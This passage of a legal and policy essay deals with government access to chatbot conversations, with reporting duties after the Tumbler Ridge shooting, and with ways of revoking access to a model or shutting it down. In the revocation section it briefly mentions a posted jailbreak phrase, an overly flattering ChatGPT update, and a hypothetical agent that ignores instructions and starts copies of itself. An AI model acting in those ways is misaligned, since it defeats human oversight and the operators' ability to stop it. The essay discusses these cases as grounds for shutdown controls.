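OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts are still small by comparison. OpenAI's figures come from its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and from its transparency page, and Anthropic publishes its own figures. Each cell lists the number of requests received, then the number that led the company to disclose data.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
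|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 / 43 | 13 / 10 | 1 / 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 / 146 | 75 / 62 | 10 / 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 / not stated | 146 / not stated | 28 / not stated |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

OpenAI's six-month total of requests for user records rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794. Its weekly users also increased, from 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. Even if weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by the middle of 2026, four times the December 2024 figure, requests per user would have nearly tripled. There would still have been less than one request per million weekly users over six months.

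In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 per cent of content requests and 65 per cent of non-content requests. Anthropic did so for 7 of its 20 non-content requests. The share of requests that produced no data is a poor measure of how often the companies refused, because a request can also fail when no account matches it. One request may also cover several people. OpenAI disclosed data from 307 accounts in response to 146 non-content requests in that period.

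The table omits national security demands, which the US government lets companies report only in ranges. OpenAI reported "0-249" for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported "0-99" for all of 2024, a year late. Because both ranges begin at zero, readers cannot tell whether either company received any. OpenAI's 309 ordinary requests in that half-year could be anywhere from just over half to all of the government demands it received.

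The counts also leave out private lawsuits, for which OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure, and reports that companies send to the authorities without being asked. They omit demands sent to a business customer rather than the developer, and Anthropic encourages agencies to ask the customer first. The counts don't list reverse searches separately, although a single one might expose thousands of people. EFF, the American digital rights group, wants AI companies to publish the number of bulk orders they receive and to fight such orders in court.

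### Does the Constitution require a warrant?

OpenAI requires a warrant before it hands over users' conversations, but it is less certain that the US Constitution does. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of a crime generally needs a warrant. But under the *third-party doctrine*, police do not "search" a person when they collect records that the person voluntarily gave to a business. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in cases about a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in 1976 and the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled in 1979. Applied strictly, it would leave every chatbot conversation without Fourth Amendment protection.

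Courts have since narrowed that rule. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of one man's emails without a warrant, and a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails stored by their provider. The ruling is binding in only four states, but large technology companies adopted it everywhere. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of records showing which mobile phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court reasoned that these records revealed far more than a bank slip, and that people did not really "share" them because a phone is necessary for normal life.

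On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* extended this to a geofence warrant. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then the wider movements of nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search, even though it covered only two hours and the data came from a company. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on the location feature. She reasoned that almost everything people do on a phone requires them to switch something on, and that they don't lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

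*Chatrie* concerned location data, and the opinion does not mention chatbots. The first of *Carpenter*'s reasons applies easily to chatbot records. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a conference panel held before the *Chatrie* ruling, argues that a chat history reveals more than a map of someone's movements because it can contain their private thoughts about illness, belief and love. Police can also search months of chat history at little cost.

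The second reason is harder to apply. Kagan wrote that people do not share location data "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". Somebody who types a question into ChatGPT wants OpenAI's software to use it, much as a bank customer wants the bank to process a cheque. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a federal judge in a civil case reasoned similarly in January 2026 that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". But email also passes through a company's software, and Kagan listed emails and documents among the things a user reasonably regards as his own. Justice Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would ask whether the data belong to the user as property. He stressed that Chatrie could edit, export and delete his records, and ChatGPT users can at least export and delete theirs.

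Courts will probably require a warrant for conversations. Names and payment details look more like the old bank records, so a subpoena will probably still be enough. Justice Alito thought the line unclear even for older services. In a part of his dissent that no other justice joined, he asked whether police now need a warrant for a person's Google search history, and answered that under the third-party doctrine they do not.

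*Chatrie* offers less guidance on reverse prompt searches. The Court held that police had conducted a search, but left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. It did not settle whether a judge may authorise a search of everyone who typed a certain sentence. Justice Jackson would also have rejected the warrant's later stages. She pointed out that police first sought fuller data and account information for all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A defendant who successfully challenges a warrant can still go to prison. The trial judge found that the warrant in *Chatrie* plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

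### The Stored Communications Act and the Tumbler Ridge logs

Congress could give chats firmer protection by statute, and may already have done so unintentionally in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which it wrote with email and rented computers in mind. The Act bars certain companies from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, with exceptions for warrants, emergencies and a few other cases. It covers services that let people send and receive electronic messages, and services that store or process data for the public.

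Pfefferkorn argues that the Act covers chatbots. For more than twenty years, she writes, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. The government also cited the Act in its application for the ChatGPT warrant, though she admits that the agent may have reused a standard form. The lawyers on Perkins Coie's panel also thought that the Act covers many chatbots, but warned that a court might disagree because its definitions are old.

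According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Corley ruled on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The case arose from a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI cited the Act among its reasons for keeping the killer's ChatGPT conversations secret. Judge Corley ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives.

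This is weaker than a ruling that the Act does not apply. OpenAI had to give compelling reasons for secrecy and lost because it did not. Another judge who heard a fuller argument could reach a different result.

If courts exclude chatbots from the Act, it will no longer stop a developer from volunteering conversations to the police. Users would then depend on the company's promises and any other privacy laws that apply, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not a company acting on its own initiative. Police would also lose the Act as a legal basis for their usual preservation requests and for many of the gag orders that accompany warrants.

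### A court order to stop deleting

No known police demand comes close in scale to what the New York Times and other newspapers obtained from OpenAI in their copyright lawsuit. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep users' conversations. Belanger (2025) reports in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* that the order covered even temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang, rejected OpenAI's objection that the order broke its privacy commitments.

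One ChatGPT user tried to intervene, arguing that the preservation order created a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Judge Wang answered that "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency", according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* reports that OpenAI stored the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

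In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would first remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the newspapers could do with what remained. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that the disclosure was far out of proportion to the dispute. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

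The order gave no logs to the police, as Wang said. But a warrant can still cover data kept in a separate storage system, so while the order lasted, an agency with a valid warrant could have asked for conversations that users believed they had deleted.

### Orders to change a product

A state may also want a company to build something. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software for the FBI. The FBI had a locked iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, and feared that the phone would erase itself after ten wrong passcodes. It wanted a version of the operating system without that limit, so a computer could try every code. Only Apple could provide one, because an iPhone accepts only system software signed with Apple's private key.

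The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the act that made a telephone company help record the numbers dialled on a suspect's line, partly because the work was not very burdensome. Apple replied that designing a weaker operating system would be a very heavy burden, and that Congress had never authorised such an order. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in another case that month. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help, and the government dropped its demand before any appeals court ruled.

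AI developers would find it harder to use Apple's argument about burden. The developer of a hosted model can already change how it treats one account, and the user has no copy of the software to inspect. An order to keep one customer's conversations, despite a promise of zero retention, might only require the developer to change a setting. An order to build a new classifier to detect political speech would be closer to what the FBI asked of Apple.

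### British and Chinese powers

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly allows the home secretary to issue a *technical capability notice*, which requires a communications company to maintain the ability to give access when served with a warrant. A judicial commissioner, normally a senior judge, must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal its existence without permission. The Act defines communications companies so broadly that it probably covers the developers of hosted chatbots.

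In early 2025 news leaked that Apple had received such a notice, demanding access to cloud backups encrypted with keys that only the users held. The demand reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew that form of encryption from British customers in February rather than build a way in, and challenged the notice before a tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Newspapers reported in October that ministers had issued a new notice limited to British users.

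Britain can also send orders for user data directly to American companies under a US-UK agreement that took effect in 2022. Many other countries have to ask the US government for legal help. OpenAI says, however, that it may answer a foreign order directly if the order is valid where it was issued and consistent with US law and human rights norms. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary handles requests about users in most of Europe and requires an order authorised by an Irish judge.

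Chinese law gives fewer people a say in whether an agency gets the data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security services, and to keep network logs for at least six months. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires these agencies to follow "strict approval procedures" when they collect data, but the approval comes from within the state hierarchy. Chinese police also issue their own search warrants in ordinary criminal cases.

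A Chinese developer that wanted to resist a government demand would have no independent judge to turn to, whereas Apple twice stalled a demand by going to court. Powers to demand user records apply to data that a company holds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek stores conversations from its own app in China, but receives nothing from people who run its open-weight models on their own computers.

### Keeping less, and who bears the cost

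In July 2025, Google began storing location histories on users' phones instead of its servers, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants. An AI developer can do something similar by deleting conversations quickly, leaving them with the customer, or keeping statistics without the text. This protects users from both secret and public demands, whatever the courts decide about chatbots.

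A court can order a company to stop deleting records, as Wang did, but it cannot recover what the company erased before the order. Her order also exempted zero-retention customers, so an agreement never to store the text protected customers better than a promise to delete it later. Governments may try to block such protections before companies adopt them. A 2024 amendment to the British Act lets ministers require selected companies to give notice before making product changes that would reduce the state's access.

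Deleting user records can deprive people other than the police of evidence. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and did not alert the police. If it had erased the account's conversations within 30 days, the families now suing would have much less evidence of what the company knew.

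## When the law requires monitoring or reporting

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer when it decided not to. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that American law allows AI companies to warn the authorities about a dangerous user but does not clearly require them to. Since the killings, Canada's government has proposed new duties for chatbot companies, and victims' families have asked American courts to hold OpenAI liable for not alerting the police. Either the new duties or the lawsuits could make monitoring less voluntary. This matters in the United States because a company that searches its users' conversations on the government's orders may count as part of the government under the Constitution.

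### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge who had been discussing gun violence. Staff debated whether to call the police. The province of British Columbia alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has yet tested the claim.

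OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not refer the user to the police, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed two members of her family at home and six people at her former school, five of them pupils aged 12 or 13. She injured about 25 others and then killed herself.

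Banning a user stops them from misusing one company's product, but it doesn't protect the people they may be planning to hurt, and the user can go to another chatbot.

Before the shooting, OpenAI's published test for a referral was an "imminent threat" to others. Afterwards, the company told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria, according to arcanistzed in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. The wording in its April 2026 policy, "imminent and credible risk", is hardly looser, but how much reviewers may infer has changed.

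The word "imminent" is still a problem. The attack came eight months after the flag, so even a reviewer who knew the date could hardly have called it imminent in June 2025. A test of imminence excludes early warnings, which would give the police the most time to act but are also the hardest to tell apart from fiction, anger or fantasy.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It covers large chatbots as well as social media. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. It does not directly order companies to report dangerous users to the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to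 suspect that there is a risk" of somebody killing or seriously injuring another person, even if the risk is not imminent. This standard could have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, but it could also cover many people who will never hurt anyone.

Some of the bill's other duties would be binding. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Each company must also give the Commission a *digital safety plan* describing its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", how many notifications it made and to which agencies. The company must publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about it that could harm an investigation.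 Even so, the plan would improve on the transparency reports AI companies publish now, which don't count the warnings they send to police without being asked.

The bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but the crisis rule seems to require them to check users' messages. Software cannot interrupt someone who threatens murder unless it examines what people type. A lawyer could reconcile the two provisions by arguing that "harmful content" is a defined term that often excludes private threats typed to a chatbot, but the company would still have to screen every conversation. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties but does not exempt chatbot conversations, which are nearly all private.

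The guidelines on calling the RCMP are advice, so a company could not be fined merely for ignoring them. But the bill also lets regulators prescribe further measures for when a user expresses an intention to kill, and that power looks broad enough to make police reports compulsory later. Companies that break the binding rules would risk penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). Defying an order from the Commission could cost up to 5 per cent or 20 million.

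By 5 December 2026 the bill had reached the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing party has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The Senate must then approve the bill.

*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's testimony to the committee, counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves open: 19 for the cabinet and 31 for a Commission that does not yet exist. The Commission must publish a draft of any regulation and let the public comment before making it, as Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but thought its effectiveness would depend on these details,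 according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

### Reporting without searching

US federal law already requires an online company that discovers child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. The company doesn't have to look for such material.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. In the same six months, OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data, or about one for every 160 reports it sent.

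Child abuse images suit a reporting duty unusually well. The images are illegal, and software can compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of images that investigators have already identified. A match is strong evidence of a crime. A conversation about shooting people usually breaks no law, and a company that reports it is predicting what the user will do.

The law has withstood court challenges partly because it leaves companies free not to search their users' data. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". That freedom is also the law's main weakness, because a company that must report whatever it finds can report less by finding less. Meta, for example, reports images from public Facebook feeds but cannot scan WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default. De Mello Barreto warns that AI companies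 might likewise move their models onto users' own devices, where the companies would see nothing.

Bill C-34 would go further than American law here. It has a general clause against compulsory searches, but regulations under it could still require companies to use technology that stops people from uploading child abuse images.

### When a company becomes the state's agent

Under the *private-search rule*, a company that searches a customer's files for its own reasons does not violate the Fourth Amendment. Without a warrant, the police may look only at what the company has already found. If the company was searching on the government's behalf, courts treat it as a *government agent*, and the search must meet the Fourth Amendment's standard, which often means getting a warrant.

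Under this rule, a law that forced companies to scan for murderers could make it harder to convict the people they caught, because a judge can exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to a customer's email as known child abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments. The appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was part of the government or its agent, although it was formally a private body. The court also held that the analyst had searched further than AOL, since nobody at AOL had opened the email. Its reasoning about NCMEC shows that a private organisation can become a government agent if the state gives it an investigator's job, though the court did not hold that AOL was one.

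The Supreme Court has never set a clear test for when that happens, but Lu describes several that lower courts use. Some courts ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own ends. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the government and the company cooperated closely, or whether the company was doing a job that belongs to the state.

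Companies have found it easy to show that they had their own reasons for searching. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had "an independent business purpose" for looking for abuse images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the court noted that the law required Google to report known images but not to scan for them, so Google was not a government agent when it scanned.

Courts disagree about whether investigators may open files without a warrant when only software has examined them. Two federal appeals courts, including the one that decided *Ackerman*, have held that investigators went beyond the private search when they opened files or emails that no employee had viewed. Two others have allowed investigators to open flagged files. One of them reasoned that Google's matching was so reliable that opening the file revealed nothing new.

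That second argument would be much weaker for an AI company's violence classifier, which estimates what somebody intends and can easily be wrong. The police have a better case for reading passages without a warrant if a company employee has already read them. Human review protects users from mistaken reports, but it may also let the state read more about them without a warrant.

### Testing the rules against the agency problem

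De Mello Barreto compares several ways to regulate the misuse of AI. The simplest is to leave monitoring to the companies. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act, generally lets them inspect communications with users' consent or to run and protect their services, and lets them disclose communications in an emergency. The agency problem is small because the state hasn't ordered the monitoring. But officials can pressure a company privately, and a company unsure of its legal position may hand over more than the law requires. Clear legal limits could therefore protect users better than the present informal arrangements.

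A second option is to require companies to report serious incidents they discover. A California bill, SB 1047, would have given AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, but the governor vetoed it. Such a duty resembles the law on child abuse images, so it should pass the agency test. It would also let other developers learn about a dangerous user whom one company had banned. But like that law, it would give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

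Legislators could close that gap by making companies keep records, as they did with banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report certain large ones. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the stored records. A bank that files a customer's cheque isn't searching for anything, so the agency problem is again modest. But conversations with a chatbot reveal much more than cheques do. De Mello Barreto thinks that after *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone location records, courts might be suspicious of a rule that covered everybody's chats.

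He therefore suggests limiting the software to scanning for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. The law would bar companies from sending unflagged conversations in bulk, set deadlines for deletion and stop the police from using the material in cases involving lesser crimes. An independent board would check whether the monitoring was gradually expanding, and users could sue over improper access.

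These are sensible limits, but they don't solve the agency problem. A law that requires scanning requires a search, and *Rosenow* depended on the law not requiring one. The limits would help the government argue that the search was reasonable, but they would not make it a private search.

Lu asks the same question about cloud companies. Her main example is the US Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on foreign customers' training runs, which was in part a *customer-identity rule* requiring companies to report who the customer is. Companies already hold names, payment details and figures on computing use, and under the third-party doctrine the Constitution probably gives this information little protection. Reporting it looks much like the reporting that banks do.

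The draft went further, however, by covering models whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks, and it did not explain how anyone would determine what a model could do. A cloud company can count the processors a customer rents without looking at the customer's data, but it might have to inspect the training data or the model itself to learn whether the model can write malicious software. Lu thinks a duty to report only what the company already knows would probably be lawful. A duty to investigate could make the company a government agent, because the large cloud companies have no public record of examining their customers' models for their own purposes. They could point to their terms of service, which forbid illegal and malicious uses, but a court might wonder why they started checking only when a new law required it.

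Oddly, this reasoning means that a state runs less constitutional risk when it relies on a company that has long monitored its users. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already scan conversations for business and safety reasons, could easily show that they would have searched anyway, but a cloud company that had always respected its customers' privacy could not.

Encryption would give customers a further argument. Lu compares an encrypted file to a locked briefcase, whose owner can reasonably expect privacy, though the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create such an expectation. Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment, since courts can treat code as speech and the government would be dictating what the company writes. Of the two executive orders behind the draft rule, one dates from President Trump's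 first term, and he revoked the other in January 2025.

| Legal rule | What the company must do | Agency problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing, though it may report emergencies | Small, unless officials press it in private | The company decides alone |
| Report discoveries | Report the cases it knows about | Small | Companies may stop looking |
| Keep records | Store certain data in case police obtain an order | Small if it only stores them | Creates a large store of private conversations |
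| Identify customers | Report names and computing use | Small for facts it already holds, serious if it must inspect models | Reveals little about a model's purpose |
| Search for threats | Scan conversations | Serious | Courts may exclude the evidence |

If an American legislature copied Bill C-34's crisis rule, it would belong in the last row. The scan would first lead to a referral to a counsellor, which raises few problems with evidence. But if the company then sent the same conversation to the police, a defendant could argue that the state had ordered the search that uncovered it. In Canada, section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects against unreasonable searches, and *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement from the Department of Justice Canada, lists it among the rights the bill may affect.

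### A million false alarms

Even a lawful search may wrongly flag far too many people. If a chatbot has 1 billion users and one in a million is planning serious violence, there are 1,000 planners. Suppose the company's classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners and about 1 million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous.

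The classifier in this example is quite good, but planners are so rare that a tiny error rate among everyone else produces many more false flags than correct ones. If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would have to investigate more than a thousand people for each planner they found.

Human review greatly increases the share of reports that are correct. If reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the flagged planners and mistakenly pass on 1 per cent of the innocent people, the police receive 810 correct reports and about 10,000 wrong ones, or one planner for every 12 or so innocent people. If a more experienced team then checks these cases, recognising 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly passing on 5 per cent of the others, the police receive 729 correct reports and about 500 wrong ones, so more than half of the people they investigate are planners.

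The loss of privacy comes before the additional check, when strangers read the conversations of a million people who have done nothing wrong. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for a hundred people. The additional check also misses 81 planners, bringing the total missed to 271 of the original 1,000. The calculation overstates how much the second team helps, because that team reads the same text as the first and will probably misunderstand some of the same jokes and short stories.

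The legal threshold affects these figures too. Suppose the law replaced "imminent and credible risk" with something closer to Bill C-34's "reasonable grounds to suspect". The first team might then pass on 95 per cent of the flagged planners and 5 per cent of the innocent people. The police would hear about 45 more planners and 40,000 more innocent people, or nearly 900 for each additional planner. Some people would accept this to prevent a school shooting, especially if police visits were brief and polite. It would be harder to accept if officers arrived armed, or if the reports stayed on file for years.

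### The duty to warn

The Tumbler Ridge families can answer much of the argument based on these numbers. They say OpenAI's software had already flagged the user and its safety staff had wanted to call the police, so the company did not need to search any further. A duty to warn that began only at that point would apply to the few cases left after human review, and it would resemble the reporting duty that American courts have already accepted.

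Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits against OpenAI, and 30 more people, including teachers and pupils who were at the school, sued on 2 September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" to stay silent (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). British Columbia sued later that month, saying "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province is seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its deputy premier, Niki Sharma, also called for "strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler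 Ridge mass school shooting*).

Such a duty has a precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while an OpenAI reviewer has only a transcript and may be unable to tell a real plan from fiction. It is also uncertain what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them in June 2025. A judge has now ordered OpenAI to release the killer's conversations, which may show how specific the warning could have been.

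Critics of compulsory reporting worry more about the habits it would create than about that one call. A company that stays silent before a massacre can expect dozens of lawsuits, while an innocent person it reports may never find out who called the police. Reporting is the cautious choice for the company, whatever the reviewer thinks. An opinion article in the Epoch Times on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear duties and large fines will also push AI companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. MediaPolicy.ca describes a similar fear that the bill's rules for social media might lead companies to remove lawful posts to be safe. The argument about fines is weaker for police reports as long as the guidelines remain voluntary, but the argument about lawsuits already applies without any new law.

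Over-reporting could also reduce safety by making people less willing to confide in chatbots. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell a person, and the crisis rule in Bill C-34 depends on such disclosures. In the example above, the looser standard raised the number of planners reported after one round of human review from 810 to 855. If one planner in ten stopped confiding in the chatbot after hearing about the police visits, the number would fall to about 770, fewer than under the stricter standard.

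## Cutting off users and shutting down models

*Revocation* means withdrawing a user's, company's or country's access to a model or service. Its mildest form is closing a single account, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge killer's in June 2025. Its most drastic form is a *kill switch*, which stops a model or chip remotely. Companies built most of these controls to deal with stolen passwords, unpaid bills and faulty updates. Some American legislators now want the government to be able to command them. The US government has also blacklisted a developer, partly because it feared the developer would use such controls against the armed forces.

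### From one login to every server

In the hospital case, the developer's server checks the accountant's stolen login before passing the intruder's request to the model. Automated software uses an *API key* instead, a long secret string that identifies the paying customer. To cut the intruder off, the developer marks the login or key as invalid in its database, and the next request fails. The accountant gets a new password and goes back to work.

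This also stops an agent, because an agent has to query the model for each step. Stopping it doesn't undo the steps already taken. If the agent was halfway through rewriting a patient database, somebody has to repair it.

If the intruder opens new accounts, the developer may block a whole region. Companies can estimate a user's country from their internet address, billing address and telephone number. These blocks stop careless users, but a determined user can route the connection through another country. Blocking companies with certain owners takes longer because someone has to find out who owns them.

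A developer can withdraw a model version when the model itself has a fault. Suppose the intruder discovers a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training, and posts it online. Closing accounts one by one would be too slow to stop people from using the phrase, but the developer can send everyone's requests to an older version on which it doesn't work. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company began restoring the old version three days after it had finished releasing the new one, and took about 24 hours to do so in order to keep the service stable.

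Stopping the servers is for the rare case in which the model itself is the danger, such as an agent inside the developer's own network that ignores instructions and starts more copies of itself. Closing accounts would not help because no customer account is involved. Engineers have to end the programs that run the model on thousands of machines, some owned by cloud partners, and disable the software that automatically restarts failed programs.

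| Method | Usual speed | Undoing it | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a login or key | Seconds to minutes | Issue a new one | One user or customer |
| Block a region | Minutes to hours | Lift the block | Everybody there who doesn't disguise their location |
| Bar companies by owner | Weeks | Readmit them, if they haven't moved to a rival | Innocent and suspect customers alike |
| Withdraw a model version | Minutes to a day | Restore the saved version | Everybody whose software depends on that version |
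| Stop the servers | Minutes to hours | Restart, perhaps over several hours | Everybody |

All of these methods depend on the request passing through a machine that the developer or its partner controls, so they don't work on an open-weight model running on someone's own computer or on a stolen copy of a closed model. The publisher of an open-weight model can revoke the licence, which ends legal permission to use the file, but the file still works. If attackers are using a copy, shutting down the hosted version may help them, because only the people defending against them lose access.

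A developer may also be unable to shut down a lawful copy of its model remotely. It may install the model on a customer's closed network and keep no connection to it, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon.

### Who ordered the cut-off, and against whom

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped offering Claude to companies majority-owned by firms from China or other countries where Claude isn't available. It had already barred users inside China, but Chinese firms could still get access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic said Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to help build competing models or military systems. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. No government had ordered the ban, but staff at a Singapore subsidiary lost access because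 of what a government might make their employer do, and they had no independent body to appeal to.

Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his email account because of US sanctions. Judges at the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister at his request. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan, which made it illegal for American companies to provide him with services. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft or the court's staff disabled the account.

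The US government made it a crime to provide services to one man, and whoever controlled his email cut it off without the government having to order it. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, according to press reports.

In September 2025 Microsoft used the same kind of control against a state. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft checked the report against its own business records, which showed how much storage in the Netherlands and how many AI services Israel's defence ministry was using. It said it did not read the unit's files, out of respect for customers' privacy. The records supported parts of the report, and Microsoft disabled the services concerned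 seven weeks after it was published. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

Anthropic and Microsoft could have decided differently about their Chinese and Israeli customers. In Khan's case, an American company had no lawful choice, so a promise in a contract would not have protected him, but a provider outside American jurisdiction was able to and did.

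### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reverses the usual positions because the state feared what the developer might do to it. The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic relaxed its normal rules for the Pentagon to allow work such as offensive cyber operations. Throughout, it kept two restrictions that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

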